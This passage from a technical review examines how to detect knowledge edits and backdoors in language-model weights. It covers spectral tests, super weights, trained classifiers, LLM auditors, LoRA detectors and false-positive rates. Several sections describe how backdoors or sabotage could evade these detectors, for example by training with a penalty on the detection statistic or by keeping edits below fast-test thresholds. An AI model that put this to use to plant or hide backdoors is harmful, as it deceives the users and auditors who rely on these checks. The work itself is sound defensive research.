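WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that Martin developed for analysing weight matrices, includes a test for unusually large weights that works on the spectrum. It needs only the checkpoint. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, give the procedure:

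1. Take one weight matrix and permute all its entries at random. Every value survives, but it lands in a random position.
2. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix.
3. Fit the Marchenko-Pastur law to them. The tool picks the variance that best matches the bulk.
4. Flag every singular value that lies above the bulk edge by more than the Tracy-Widom scale.

Shuffling destroys any pattern that depends on the weights' positions, including the correlations that training builds between rows or columns. If the weights' values are unremarkable, the shuffled spectrum should fit the Marchenko-Pastur law, and any outlier that remains must come from the values themselves. Prakash and Martin call such an outlier a correlation trap. *SETOL* explains the name by suggesting that whatever causes the outlier may "trap" the useful correlations in the unshuffled matrix and keep them from forming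 a heavy tail.

This test should miss an ordinary ROME edit. With an edit of strength 5 in the worked matrix, the largest singular value before shuffling is 5.12, more than three times the bulk edge. The edit changes a typical weight by 8% of a standard deviation, and after shuffling, these changes resemble a little extra noise. They raise the total variance by 0.6%, and the largest singular value falls back to about 1.50 (own calculation).

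There are two exceptions. If both Λ and C⁻¹k concentrate on a few coordinates, the edit is nearly sparse and may contain a weight large enough to leave a trap after shuffling. *SETOL* points out that a shifted mean also leaves a trap, because adding a constant to every weight adds a rank-one component that shuffling doesn't change. In the worked matrix, a mean of 1.1% of the standard deviation is enough to leave one (own calculation).

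An edit hardly moves the mean, though. By shifting the mean, it adds a rank-one component whose strength is θ times the product of two cosines, those of Λ and C⁻¹k with the all-ones direction. The cosine for C⁻¹k is 0.6 in the earlier example where 80% of the rows move one way. The cosine for Λ is typically 1/64 if its direction is random. With these values, θ would need to be about 75 for the edit to leave a trap (own calculation).

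Shuffling discards the positions of the weights, so the test can use only the list of their values, which could also be inspected directly. Prakash and Martin consider this option but object that any cut-off on the largest weights would be arbitrary and would depend on the scale of the weights and the architecture. They also find that the distribution of weights looks roughly exponential in some checkpoints and closer to a power law in others, which makes fits to its tail unstable. The fitted edge of the shuffled spectrum adjusts to the scale automatically. However, a cut-off based on the spectrum misses altered weights of 10 or 50 standard deviations, which is a serious drawback for detecting tampering. An investigator can adjust for scale just as easily by dividing each weight by the standard deviation of the matrix.

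### Traps that came from training

The evidence on traps comes mainly from networks trained too aggressively or for too long. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs trained a three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits at different learning rates. At 16 times the normal rate, the largest singular value of the first layer's shuffled matrix lay at the bulk edge. At 32 times the normal rate, one singular value separated from the bulk, and accuracy fell on both the training data and new data.

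The grokking studies follow networks over much longer training runs. In grokking, a network soon fits its training examples perfectly but learns to handle new ones only after much more training. Prakash and Martin kept training beyond that point and saw performance on new examples fall again, while the network still answered the training examples perfectly. They named this phase anti-grokking, and traps appeared along with it.

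Their digit classifier had 200 units in each hidden layer and was trained on 1,000 images for 10 million steps. Neither of the two layers they tracked had any traps after 100,000 steps or after a million. At the end, the first layer had 7.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.6, and the second had one. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, cut the first layer's count to two and reduced the loss of accuracy.

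The contrast was clearer in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. None of its eight weight matrices had traps until anti-grokking, when each had between three and seven. The MLP output and embedding matrices had the most, with seven each. Average accuracy on new sums fell from 97% to 68%. In an eight-layer GPT-2-style model trained on invented facts, traps also appeared as accuracy on new questions fell.

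The largest weights in the digit classifier are about as large as the theory requires. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* reports extreme values of −14.78 and 5.67 in the first layer and −4.68 in the second. If the other weights still had their initial spread, a weight would need a magnitude of about 3.3 in the first layer or 4.6 in the second to produce a trap, so the second layer's largest weight would only just produce that layer's single trap (own calculation). This check is rough because the spread must have changed somewhat in training, and Prakash and Martin say that several moderately large weights together often cause a trap.

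Nobody tampered with these networks. Prakash and Martin report that when they removed a trap confined to a few coordinates and resumed training, it usually came back, so training itself tended to produce it.

A trap doesn't have to be harmful either. To measure how much a model depends on one, Prakash and Martin replace it with a random vector, feed the model random inputs and compare its output probabilities before and after. In the three kinds of network they tested, removing some traps had almost no effect on the output and little on accuracy, while removing others changed accuracy a lot, often for the worse. An investigator could run this check on a suspect checkpoint because it requires no base model or training data, but it would not show whether training or an editor had put the trap there.

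Prakash and Martin also ran the test on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. They found many traps in both and suggest that the models may have overfitted their training data, though they call this screening evidence only. OpenAI published these checkpoints itself, so there is no reason to suspect an edit, but a rule that treats any trap as a sign of tampering would flag both.

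### Super weights

Training leaves some very large weights in language models, and a model may depend on them. Yu and colleagues traced very large activations back to the weights that cause them and found individual weights whose removal wrecks a model, which they called super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the same weights to zero in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.3 billion weights, removing two super weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. In Mistral-7B, removing one cut accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing.

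Most of the largest weights are in the MLP output matrices, which knowledge editors target. When Subramanian and colleagues ranked all the model's weights by size, these matrices held 8 of the top 10 and 52 of the top 100. The positions of the super weights also don't depend on the input. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 passages they tried.

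Subramanian and colleagues didn't run the shuffling test, but their figures suggest what it would find. They report that the largest weight in OLMo-1B has a magnitude of 0.83 and that super weights in this model average 0.206, about 58 times the magnitude of their neighbours. If the neighbours are typical, ordinary weights have a standard deviation of about 0.0044, so the largest weight is nearly 190 standard deviations in size. An MLP output matrix in this model has 2,048 by 8,192 entries, so a weight of 64 standard deviations would be enough to produce an outlier. If the largest weight is in such a matrix, as most of the top ones are, the matrix would probably fail the shuffling test, since the weight is about three times the size needed (own calculation).

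The weight would also make its row more than twice as long as a typical one, so such weights are one possible source of the unusually long rows discussed earlier.

Super weights therefore cause false alarms in every test that looks for extreme values. A simple search for weights beyond 6.2 standard deviations would flag the clean OLMo-1B matrix even more decisively than the shuffling test did. Raising the cut-off above the largest natural weight would stop these alarms, but the search would then miss any planted weight below the cut-off.

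Training can also leave large weights that the model doesn't need, so a large weight isn't evidence of tampering just because removing it does no harm. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest MLP output weights in each of five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and saw no measurable effect, even though the largest weights in the Qwen model reach 1.20, more than in OLMo-1B. These five models may still have super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues chose which weights to zero by size alone, without tracing activations, and may have zeroed the wrong ones.

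If the investigator has a model related to the suspect one, the positions of the large weights are better evidence of an edit than their sizes. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only a model's super weights, those weights changed in value by 8% on average and by 31% at most. A natural super weight should therefore be easy to recognise at the same position in a related model, even after further training, whereas a planted weight would be missing there (own suggestion).

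Sabotage that removes a large weight is harder to detect. Setting Mistral-7B's super weight to a small random number ruins the model but makes the matrix look more like a random one, so the tests for large weights would all miss the change. Setting it to exactly zero would be easier to detect, because exact zeros are rare among trained weights and a search of the file would find one.

### Sparse directions hidden in random data

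A single altered weight is the easiest case of a more general problem. Suppose an edit uses all 16,384 neurons of the worked matrix but writes to only k of the 4,096 hidden-state coordinates. It alters k unknown rows, each perhaps by too little to notice. Statisticians study the task of finding such rows as sparse principal component analysis, in which a hidden direction with few non-zero coordinates adds a little variance to random data.

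With unlimited computing time, the investigator could compute the largest singular value of every possible set of k rows and look for an unusually high one. Leaving out most of the matrix removes most of the noise. Up to constants and logarithms, this search succeeds once θ² exceeds √(k/n), where n is the number of columns. The known fast methods, such as looking for rows that are slightly too long, need θ² of about k/√n. When k is larger than the square root of the number of rows, the ordinary spectral threshold is lower than k/√n, and the best fast method is to check the largest singular value of the whole matrix.

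For k = 64 in the worked matrix, the exhaustive search needs a θ² of about 1/16, while the fast methods need about 1/2, the square of the 0.707 threshold. The omitted factors narrow this gap at this modest size, but the search is still infeasible because there are about 10^142 ways to choose 64 rows out of 4,096 (own calculation).

Most specialists believe that no fast method can close the gap. *Complexity Theoretic Lower Bounds for Sparse Principal Component Detection* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013) shows that, in part of the range, a fast and reliable test would also solve the planted clique problem, which asks whether a random network contains a hidden group of points that are all linked to one another. Researchers have looked for a fast solution to that problem for decades without success. This is strong evidence, but not proof, because nobody has proved that planted clique is hard.

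Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if finding sparse directions is computationally hard, no efficient test can tell certain altered networks with random features from clean ones, even with full access to the weights.

The proof doesn't apply directly to trained language models. It covers networks whose hidden-layer weights are drawn at random from a known distribution and not trained afterward. This gives "clean" an exact meaning and lets the randomness hide the alteration. Nobody can write down the corresponding distribution for a trained language model, so the claim that an altered matrix looks like a clean one can't be stated precisely.

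The hardness argument also covers only edits designed to stay below what fast tests can detect. ROME edits are not designed to avoid detection, their directions are usually dense, and the ones Youssef and colleagues made in the two GPT models would have produced outliers in a random matrix.

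## Detectors trained or tuned on known cases

Researchers can build a detector from example checkpoints without a formula for what training produces. They collect some checkpoints that they have edited themselves and others that they presume to be clean, reduce each one to a few numbers called features, and fit a rule that separates the two groups. The clean examples serve as the baseline, so the detector's measured error rate applies to a new checkpoint only if that checkpoint resembles the ones in the collection.

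The recent detectors of this kind look for backdoors, not changed facts. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Some backdoors alter only a small part of a model's weights, as ROME edits do, so these detectors are the closest evidence there is on learned tests for knowledge edits.

### A classifier for one kind of edit

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, trained a classifier that needs no base model. They collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. The edited checkpoints are 38 variants each of three open models, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The clean ones are the three originals and other publicly released pretrained, instruction-tuned and distilled models.

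The classifier reads mainly the last MLP layer, where all the edits are. In a gated MLP, each neuron has one row in the gate matrix, one row in the up-projection and one column in the output matrix. The classifier uses five features:

- Write magnitude is the length of the longest column of the output matrix, on a log scale, compared with the layer's other columns.
- Token alignment is the largest cosine between that column and the direction that the model's final output layer assigns to any token.
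- Gate and up alignment is the cosine between the same neuron's gate row and its up-projection row.
- The three-projection sum adds the logarithms of a neuron's three lengths. The score is the most unusual sum in the layer, high or low.
- Rank agreement ranks the neurons by each of the three lengths and looks for a neuron near the top or bottom of all three rankings.

Zeng and colleagues derived the first three features from their knowledge of the edits. The other two came from consulting a language model that had information about the editing code. A logistic regression combines the features into a probability, and the classifier flags a checkpoint when that probability is at least 0.5. Zeng and colleagues fitted the classifier on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66 (35 edited and 31 clean). The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

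| Features | AUC | Edited checkpoints flagged (of 35) | Clean checkpoints flagged (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write magnitude | 0.86 | 25 | 5 |
| Token alignment | 0.94 | 27 | 3 |
| Gate and up alignment | 0.89 | 27 | 4 |
| These three together | 0.97 | 28 | 3 |
| Three-projection sum | 0.76 | 29 | 14 |
| Rank agreement | 0.78 | 30 | 10 |
| These two together | 0.87 | 32 | 10 |
| All five | 0.98 | 32 | 3 |

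The full classifier detected 91.4% of the edited test checkpoints, with a false-positive rate of 9.7% per checkpoint. The features based on unusual lengths in all three matrices did much worse on clean models. The three-projection sum alone flagged nearly half of them, so many unedited models seem to have a neuron with extreme weights in their last layer. A super weight, for example, would lengthen its neuron's column.

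The classifier was tested only on models that also had edited variants in its training set, so the test shows little about edits in other models. Each of the three models has 38 edited variants and the test set contains only 35 edited checkpoints, so the training set must include variants of all three (own calculation). Most variants of a model differ only in a few numerical settings and in the trigger.

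The classifier may also have learned to recognise the three models. Every variant keeps nearly all the neurons of its original, so if the original contains a neuron with an extreme score, all 38 variants inherit that score regardless of the edit. A classifier that flags every model with that score would classify the 38 variants correctly and misclassify only the original. A random split would put about one of the three originals in the test set (own calculation), so the test would barely reveal this problem. Training on two of the models and testing on the third, including its original, would be a much better test.

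Zeng and colleagues also prove a conditional guarantee for a simpler rule, which flags a neuron when the product of its three lengths exceeds a cut-off. For the smallest version of their edit, they show that this product must exceed a certain bound at every altered neuron, and that the bound rises with the strength of the edit's effect on the model's output. A cut-off below this bound therefore catches every altered neuron. It flags no others if every unaltered neuron's product is below the cut-off, but an investigator with only the checkpoint doesn't know how large those products can get. The guarantee doesn't cover the trained classifier.

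The classifier would probably miss a ROME edit, which usually changes a middle layer. Computing the same features in the edited layer wouldn't help much. In the worked random-matrix example, an edit of strength 5 stands out clearly in the spectrum but lengthens a typical column by only 0.3%, and the columns of the unedited matrix already vary in length by about 1.1% (own calculation).

### Language models as auditors

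Zeng and colleagues also had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audit all 217 checkpoints. Each audit was a new session with one checkpoint and a two-hour limit. The auditor had no base model and no hint about the trigger or where an edit might be. It could inspect the checkpoint's weights and run it, and it had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". In the table, "no decision" combines the undetermined answers with four audits that failed.

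| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (72.8%) | 0 | 31 (27.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1.0%) | 0 | 102 (99.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56.1%) | 47 (41.2%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (1.9%) | 96 (93.2%) | 5 (4.9%) |

Astra never labeled a checkpoint clean, so it doesn't help an investigator who wants to clear one. Opus doesn't help much either, because 47 of the 143 checkpoints it labeled clean had been edited. For an investigator who acts only on the answer "tampered", Astra is the better auditor, with more detections and fewer false alarms than Opus.

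Both auditors flagged a smaller share of clean checkpoints than the classifier did, but they also missed more edits. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the auditors judged every checkpoint and the classifier judged only the 66 in its test set. The auditors could also run the model, so their results don't show how much they could learn from the weights alone. Each auditor examined each checkpoint once, so the results don't show how often a second audit would give the same answer.

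In a smaller trial, one session of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, examined an edited Nemotron checkpoint, and another examined the original. The first found all seven altered neurons, but its instructions included an example that happened to name one of them. The second wrongly reported tampering because it mistook a natural activation, similar to the massive activations described earlier, for a sign of an edit.

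### A scanner that relies on behaviour

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tuned another detector, Neural Sentinel, by hand on known cases. This detector has to run the model. If the base model is available, it also subtracts the base weights from the suspect model's weights and looks for rows that changed unusually much, or for a change concentrated in a few singular directions. Without the base model, it skips this step and relies only on behavioural evidence. It feeds the suspect model rare and special tokens and compares the model's activations with those on ordinary text. It also searches the generated text for requests to run a program, download a file or take similar actions, but does not carry them out.

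The base-free version of the scanner therefore contains no spectral test. Tanveer points out that comparing the rows of a single checkpoint with one another would be a different algorithm that needs its own validation.

The scanner labels a model "backdoored" if its output contains a serious action request, "suspicious" if there is only weaker evidence, and "clean" if there is no qualifying evidence. Tanveer ran it on 22 saved models, five with backdoors and 17 without. It labeled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labeled all 17 models without backdoors "suspicious".

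The false-positive rate per checkpoint is therefore 0% or 100%, depending on whether "suspicious" counts as a flag. The suspicious verdict was uninformative here, since every clean model and one backdoored model received it. Results from a smaller panel suggest why. All five of its clean models, including Phi-2 and Mistral-7B, were marked suspicious because of unusual activations, in most cases at rare or special tokens. Activations at such tokens differ from those on ordinary text in any model.

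The zero false alarms for the strongest verdict are also weak evidence. Tanveer revised the verdict rule after seeing false alarms during development, including one caused by a harmless base64 tutorial. The 22 models influenced the rule, so they aren't an independent test of it. Several of the backdoored models are related versions of one Llama model and don't count as separate cases.

Another of Tanveer's test cases is closer to a knowledge edit. He used a ROME-style edit to make GPT-2 produce a chosen text that wasn't an action request. Comparison with the base model showed the change clearly, and practically all of it lay in a single singular component. The scanner marked the edited model suspicious, as it did every clean model. Planting a false fact usually produces no action request either, so this scanner would rarely distinguish such an edit from a clean model.

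Even comparing weights with the base model did not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. As a control, Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the original. One had an edit to three MLP output matrices, one had a backdoor trained in with LoRA, and one had a harmless LoRA adaptation. The comparison flagged all three. The most unusual row change measured 20.4 standard deviations in the edited model, 14.6 in the backdoored one and 14.1 in the harmless one.

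This result counts against the comparison only as a test of intent, because all three models had in fact been changed. The edited model had 3 altered matrices and the two LoRA models had 196 each, so counting altered matrices would have separated the edit from the LoRA models. That is only weak evidence, with one example of each kind, and an investigator can't make this count without the base model.

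### Detectors that read the change itself

Some adapters come as separate small files, so an investigator can examine the change without subtracting anything. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a classifier on such files. For each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one layer, they multiply out the adapter's update ΔW and compute five statistics from it. If ΔW has singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ and πⱼ is σⱼ divided by their sum, the statistics are:

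- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm of ΔW
- the share of the largest singular value, π₁
- the entropy of the shares, −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

The share and the entropy measure how concentrated the update is. A rank-16 adapter with equal singular values has a share of 0.06 and an entropy of 2.77, while one dominated by a single component has a share near 1 and an entropy near 0 (own calculation).

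Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute five statistics for each of four matrices and combine the 20 features into a score with logistic regression. They trained a separate detector for each of three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters to fit the detector and set its cut-off, and another 50 of each kind to test it. The benign adapters were trained on ordinary datasets for tasks such as following instructions, solving mathematics problems and writing code. Across the three models, the detectors correctly classified all 150 benign and 150 poisoned test adapters.

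This result is strong but covers a narrow set of cases. The benign test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used in calibration, and the poisoned ones used the same two kinds of trigger as in calibration. The standard setup put a rank-16 adapter in a single layer, whereas adapters on public sites differ in rank and in the layers they change. Adapters for the same model resembled one another far more than adapters for different models did, so each new model family needs its own collection of labelled adapters.

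Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured how well each statistic separates benign from poisoned adapters on its own. Averaged over the four attention matrices, the largest singular value had an AUC of only 0.62 to 0.65, and the Frobenius norm did slightly worse. The share, the entropy and the kurtosis had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.98. Poisoned updates were therefore easier to recognise by their shape than by their strength. This is a problem for spectral tests, because an update's strength determines whether it produces an outlier in a full matrix.

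Merging the adapter into the model hides that shape. If the update has 1% of the matrix's Frobenius norm and its entries are unrelated to the original weights, merging raises the norm by 0.005%. The merged matrix's excess kurtosis (the amount above a Gaussian's) moves by only about a hundred-millionth of the update's own excess kurtosis (own calculation). These statistics therefore reflect the original weights almost entirely. A strong component of the update may still produce an outlier, but so can a strong component of a benign adapter.

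### Trigger words in fine-tuned weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to identify a backdoor's trigger as well as detect the backdoor. The method doesn't run the suspect model, but it needs the base model, at least five clean fine-tuned versions of that base model, and a trusted reference.

The method subtracts the reference weights from the suspect's to get ΔW for the matrices that read the hidden state in the early layers. It then runs the base model to find the vector xₖ that each token k in the vocabulary presents to each matrix. A token's response is

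r(k) = the average of ‖ΔW xₖ‖ over the matrices at one site,

where a site is the attention or the MLP part of one layer. A large response means that fine-tuning changed how this part of the model handles the token. The method standardises each response against the clean models,

z(k) = (r(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the token's mean response and standard deviation over pairs of clean fine-tuned models. It keeps each token's highest z across the sites and reports the top-ranked token that is alphabetic and at least three characters long.

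For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method reported "ledger" out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the statistic, then tested it on triggers designed afterwards. The reported token belonged to the trigger in all eight ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and all six in GPT-2-medium. These small models were trained on a single artificial task, and no test used a model with more than about half a billion parameters. Khilar also cites earlier work in which the AUC of a weights-only adapter detector fell from 1.00 in models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

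The same statistic can also flag a model without identifying the trigger. Khilar set the cut-off at the highest score among clean models not used for calibration. This worked until he tested clean models trained with a different learning rate. Two of six then exceeded the cut-off, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to the size typical of clean models removed both false alarms, and the test still flagged every backdoored model in that run.

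The method is also vulnerable to an attacker who knows the statistic. It identified the trigger in two backdoored models, but not in either one when Khilar trained the backdoors with a penalty on the statistic. The backdoors still worked, and the models answered ordinary questions as well as before.

The method would probably fail without the subtraction. Applied directly to W′, the calculation would measure the base model's own response to each token, which would hide the much smaller contribution of the fine-tuning (own inference). Even with the subtraction, the raw responses of two unrelated clean fine-tuned models correlate at 0.78, because most of the pattern comes from the base model they share. The method found the trigger in all three cases when it standardised responses against clean models, and in none of them without that step.

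## How often clean models would be flagged

None of the base-free detectors in the previous section faced more than 103 clean checkpoints, and the tests on singular values and row alignment came with no false-positive rate at all. An investigator who scans a public model hub would meet clean models by the hundred thousand. A test can go wrong about them in three ways:

- It flags a matrix that nobody has touched since training.
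- It flags an untouched checkpoint because one of the checkpoint's many matrices crossed the cut-off.
- It flags a checkpoint that somebody modified for a legitimate reason, and the investigator reports tampering.

The last is a mistake of interpretation, because the test correctly detected a change in the matrix. This mistake becomes more frequent as the test becomes more sensitive.

### From one matrix to a whole checkpoint

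Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks with three MLP matrices each, 96 in all. If a test wrongly flags 1% of untouched matrices, independently of one another, it has a 0.99⁹⁶ = 0.38 chance of flagging none of the 96, so it flags 62% of clean checkpoints. Checking only the 32 output matrices lowers this to 28% (own calculation).

To flag no more than 5% of clean checkpoints, the test can falsely flag only about 0.05% of clean matrices, or one in 1,900. The suspect checkpoint has too few other layers to set a cut-off that strict. Setting it requires either thousands of clean matrices or an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail, and such an assumption is risky because trained matrices have natural outliers.

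The 62% figure assumes that matrices are flagged independently, but they aren't. The layers of one model share a training history, and some oddities, such as the long rows that Dewage and colleagues found, recur throughout a model, so a model with one strange matrix will often have several. Suppose that training settings raise the per-matrix false-positive rate to 10% in one model out of ten, and that the rate is zero in the other nine. The average is still 1%, but the test flags only 10% of clean checkpoints, with about ten flagged matrices in each of those (own calculation).

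Dependence between matrices can also raise the rate per checkpoint. A rule that flags the top-ranked matrix in each checkpoint has a rate of 1/96 per matrix, also about 1%, but it flags every clean checkpoint. A 1% rate per matrix is therefore compatible with any rate per checkpoint from 1% to 96%, and the only way to find a given test's rate is to count how many clean checkpoints it flags.

A per-matrix rate of 5%/96 = 0.052% keeps the checkpoint rate at or below 5% whatever the dependence between matrices, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. This guarantee covers the average over models like those used to measure the per-matrix rate. It does not cover a particular suspect whose training settings were missing from the calibration set. In the example above, such a model could be one of the odd tenth.

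### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 contains a malicious edit, and a test detects 90% of such edits. Among 100,000 checkpoints, it finds 90 of the 100 edited ones. The table shows how many of the other 99,900 it would flag (own calculation).

| False-positive rate per checkpoint | Clean checkpoints flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
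| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, because hidden edits are hard to count. The chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on this figure. If an investigator has noticed that a model gives strange answers about one politician and puts the chance of an edit at one in ten, a flag from the same test, with 5% false alarms, is correct two times out of three.

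### What a small clean sample can show

A test that flags none of the clean models in an evaluation may still have a substantial false-positive rate. If that rate is p, the chance of flagging none of n independent clean models is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%.

| Clean checkpoints tested, none flagged | Highest compatible false-positive rate |
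|---|---|
| 17 | 16% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 103 | 2.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| about 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the strongest verdict of Tanveer's scanner. An auditor that flagged none of the 103 clean checkpoints collected by Zeng and colleagues could still have a false-positive rate of up to 2.9%. GPT-6 Astra flagged one of them, so its rate could be as high as 4.5%. Zeng and colleagues' classifier flagged 3 of 31 clean checkpoints, so its rate could be as high as 23% (own calculation). If one checkpoint in 1,000 were edited, 97% of flags would be wrong even at a false-positive rate of 2.9%.

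These limits are optimistic because the clean models in such collections often share a base model. If 100 clean checkpoints come from five base models, and checkpoints with the same base always receive the same verdict, they provide only as much information as five models. Zero false alarms in five models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 45%.

### Innocent sources of edit-like structure

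Merged adapters are probably the most common innocent source of low-rank changes. A developer who fine-tunes with LoRA can publish the adapter separately or add it to the base weights and publish the sum. *Pramana* (2026), which fine-tunes language models for step-by-step logical reasoning, does both. It merges the adapter with a standard library function and publishes the result as a standalone model, with copies in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The standalone version contains a low-rank change but no separate adapter file to subtract. The experiments on intruder dimensions showed that such a change can add new outliers to most of a model's adapted matrices.

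Model merging combines the weights of several models, so the result can inherit components from any of them. If someone averages two descendants of the same base, and only one has a rank-one component of strength 2, the average has that component at strength 1. In the worked random matrix, this lowers the outlier from 2.30 to 1.58, which is still above the bulk edge of 1.5 (own calculation). The person who made the merge may not know the component is there. Some merging methods also discard the smaller weight changes before combining the rest, which leaves sparse differences from the base.

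Other developers edit models openly. Publishers of "abliterated" models remove the hidden-state direction linked to refusing requests and usually say so in the model's name. The near-zero singular value this leaves in an MLP output matrix is real evidence of an edit, but the edit is usually already disclosed. A company that uses ROME to correct an outdated fact and documents the change has also made a real edit openly.

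Rounding is the least obvious source of false flags. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and the rounding errors mostly behave like a little extra noise, but they can leave sparse traces around very large weights. In one widely used 4-bit format, each block of 32 neighbouring weights shares a scale. In the block containing OLMo-1B's largest weight, 0.83, the rounding steps would be about 0.1 wide, so the other 31 weights, typically 0.004 in size, would all become exactly zero (own calculation). An investigator who searches for exact zeros as signs of sabotage would find them there, and would find millions in any model that its developer has pruned.

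A conversion that always rounds down can create a rank-one component, because it lowers the weights by half a step on average. In the worked matrix, a step of 2.2% of the weights' standard deviation would add a component at the detection threshold (own calculation). Ordinary tools round to the nearest step, so this should happen only by mistake.

There is some evidence that quantizing a model changes its largest singular values. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a fingerprint from the largest singular values of each layer's gate matrix and scores the similarity of two models from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained further on code scored 0.97, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 8-bit conversion scored only 0.91. A test calibrated on full-precision files may therefore misjudge quantized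 ones, so it is safer to quantize the clean comparison models in the same way before setting a cut-off.

### How common such models are

Hugging Face hosts the largest public collection of models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected metadata for 1.86 million of them and linked derivatives to their parents. They distinguish fine-tuned models, adapters, quantized versions and merges, and found merges much rarer than the other three. In IBM's Granite 3.1 family, a typical small one, one base model had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantized versions and five were fine-tuned models.

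In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models, including over 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 added per day in the first seven months of 2026, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. If all the new Qwen repositories held full weights and none had been tampered with, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still raise about ten false alarms a day.

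*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number of LoRA adapters on the hub in the hundreds of thousands. For a single model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the paper reports 958 usable adapters after filtering, which removed a few with abnormally large weights, among others. An adapter with such large weights could look like a very strong edit once merged into the model.

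Derivatives also make up much of what people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download histories of 851,000 models, which account for 97.6% of all downloads from the hub. Quantization use rose fivefold over the period studied, and a new layer of intermediaries emerged, people and groups who quantize, fine-tune and repackage base models. Merges may be few, but according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), merged language models are often more popular than their parents.

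These categories don't show how many fine-tuned models contain a merged adapter, the number an investigator would most like to have. Documentation won't always help either. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* found that the parent is documented for fewer than 30% of models, and Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card, the page that describes it, is on average about half as long as its parent's.

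Harmless merged adapters could cause almost all of a test's flags, even if the test never flags an untouched checkpoint. Suppose that 20% of checkpoints contain a harmless merged adapter and the test flags half of these. Suppose also that one checkpoint in 1,000 contains a malicious edit and the test detects 90% of those. Among 100,000 checkpoints, the test would flag 10,000 for harmless adapters and 90 for malicious edits, which are fewer than 1% of the flags (own rough calculation).

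### What an adequate evaluation would contain

A detector should be tested on clean models from whole families that were not used to build it. Zeng and colleagues did not test their classifier this way, and Khilar's method produced false alarms when he changed the clean models' learning rate. Prompt-based detectors have a similar weakness. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of knowledge editing, points out that they have difficulty detecting some kinds of edit, especially when the test facts come from a different distribution than the training facts.

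The clean cases should also include benign derivatives: merged adapters of several ranks, model merges, pruned and quantized versions, and openly declared edits. The evaluators should report a separate false-positive rate for each kind, because a single average hides which kinds are flagged most often and depends on the mix they chose. Flagging a declared edit is correct if the test claims to detect modification, but a false positive if it claims to detect tampering.

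Evaluators should fix the cut-off before they look at the test models and report both error rates per checkpoint, because the AUC alone can make a test look better than it is. He et al.'s fingerprint shows this, although its purpose is to recognise related models. It perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs in a first set of 29. On a larger set of 120 pairs, with the same settings, the AUC was still 0.98, but the fingerprint recognised only 43% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Keeping half as many singular values per layer gave better results. With that setting and a cut-off of 0.9, it recognised 27 of the 30 related pairs and wrongly matched 4 of the 90 unrelated ones.

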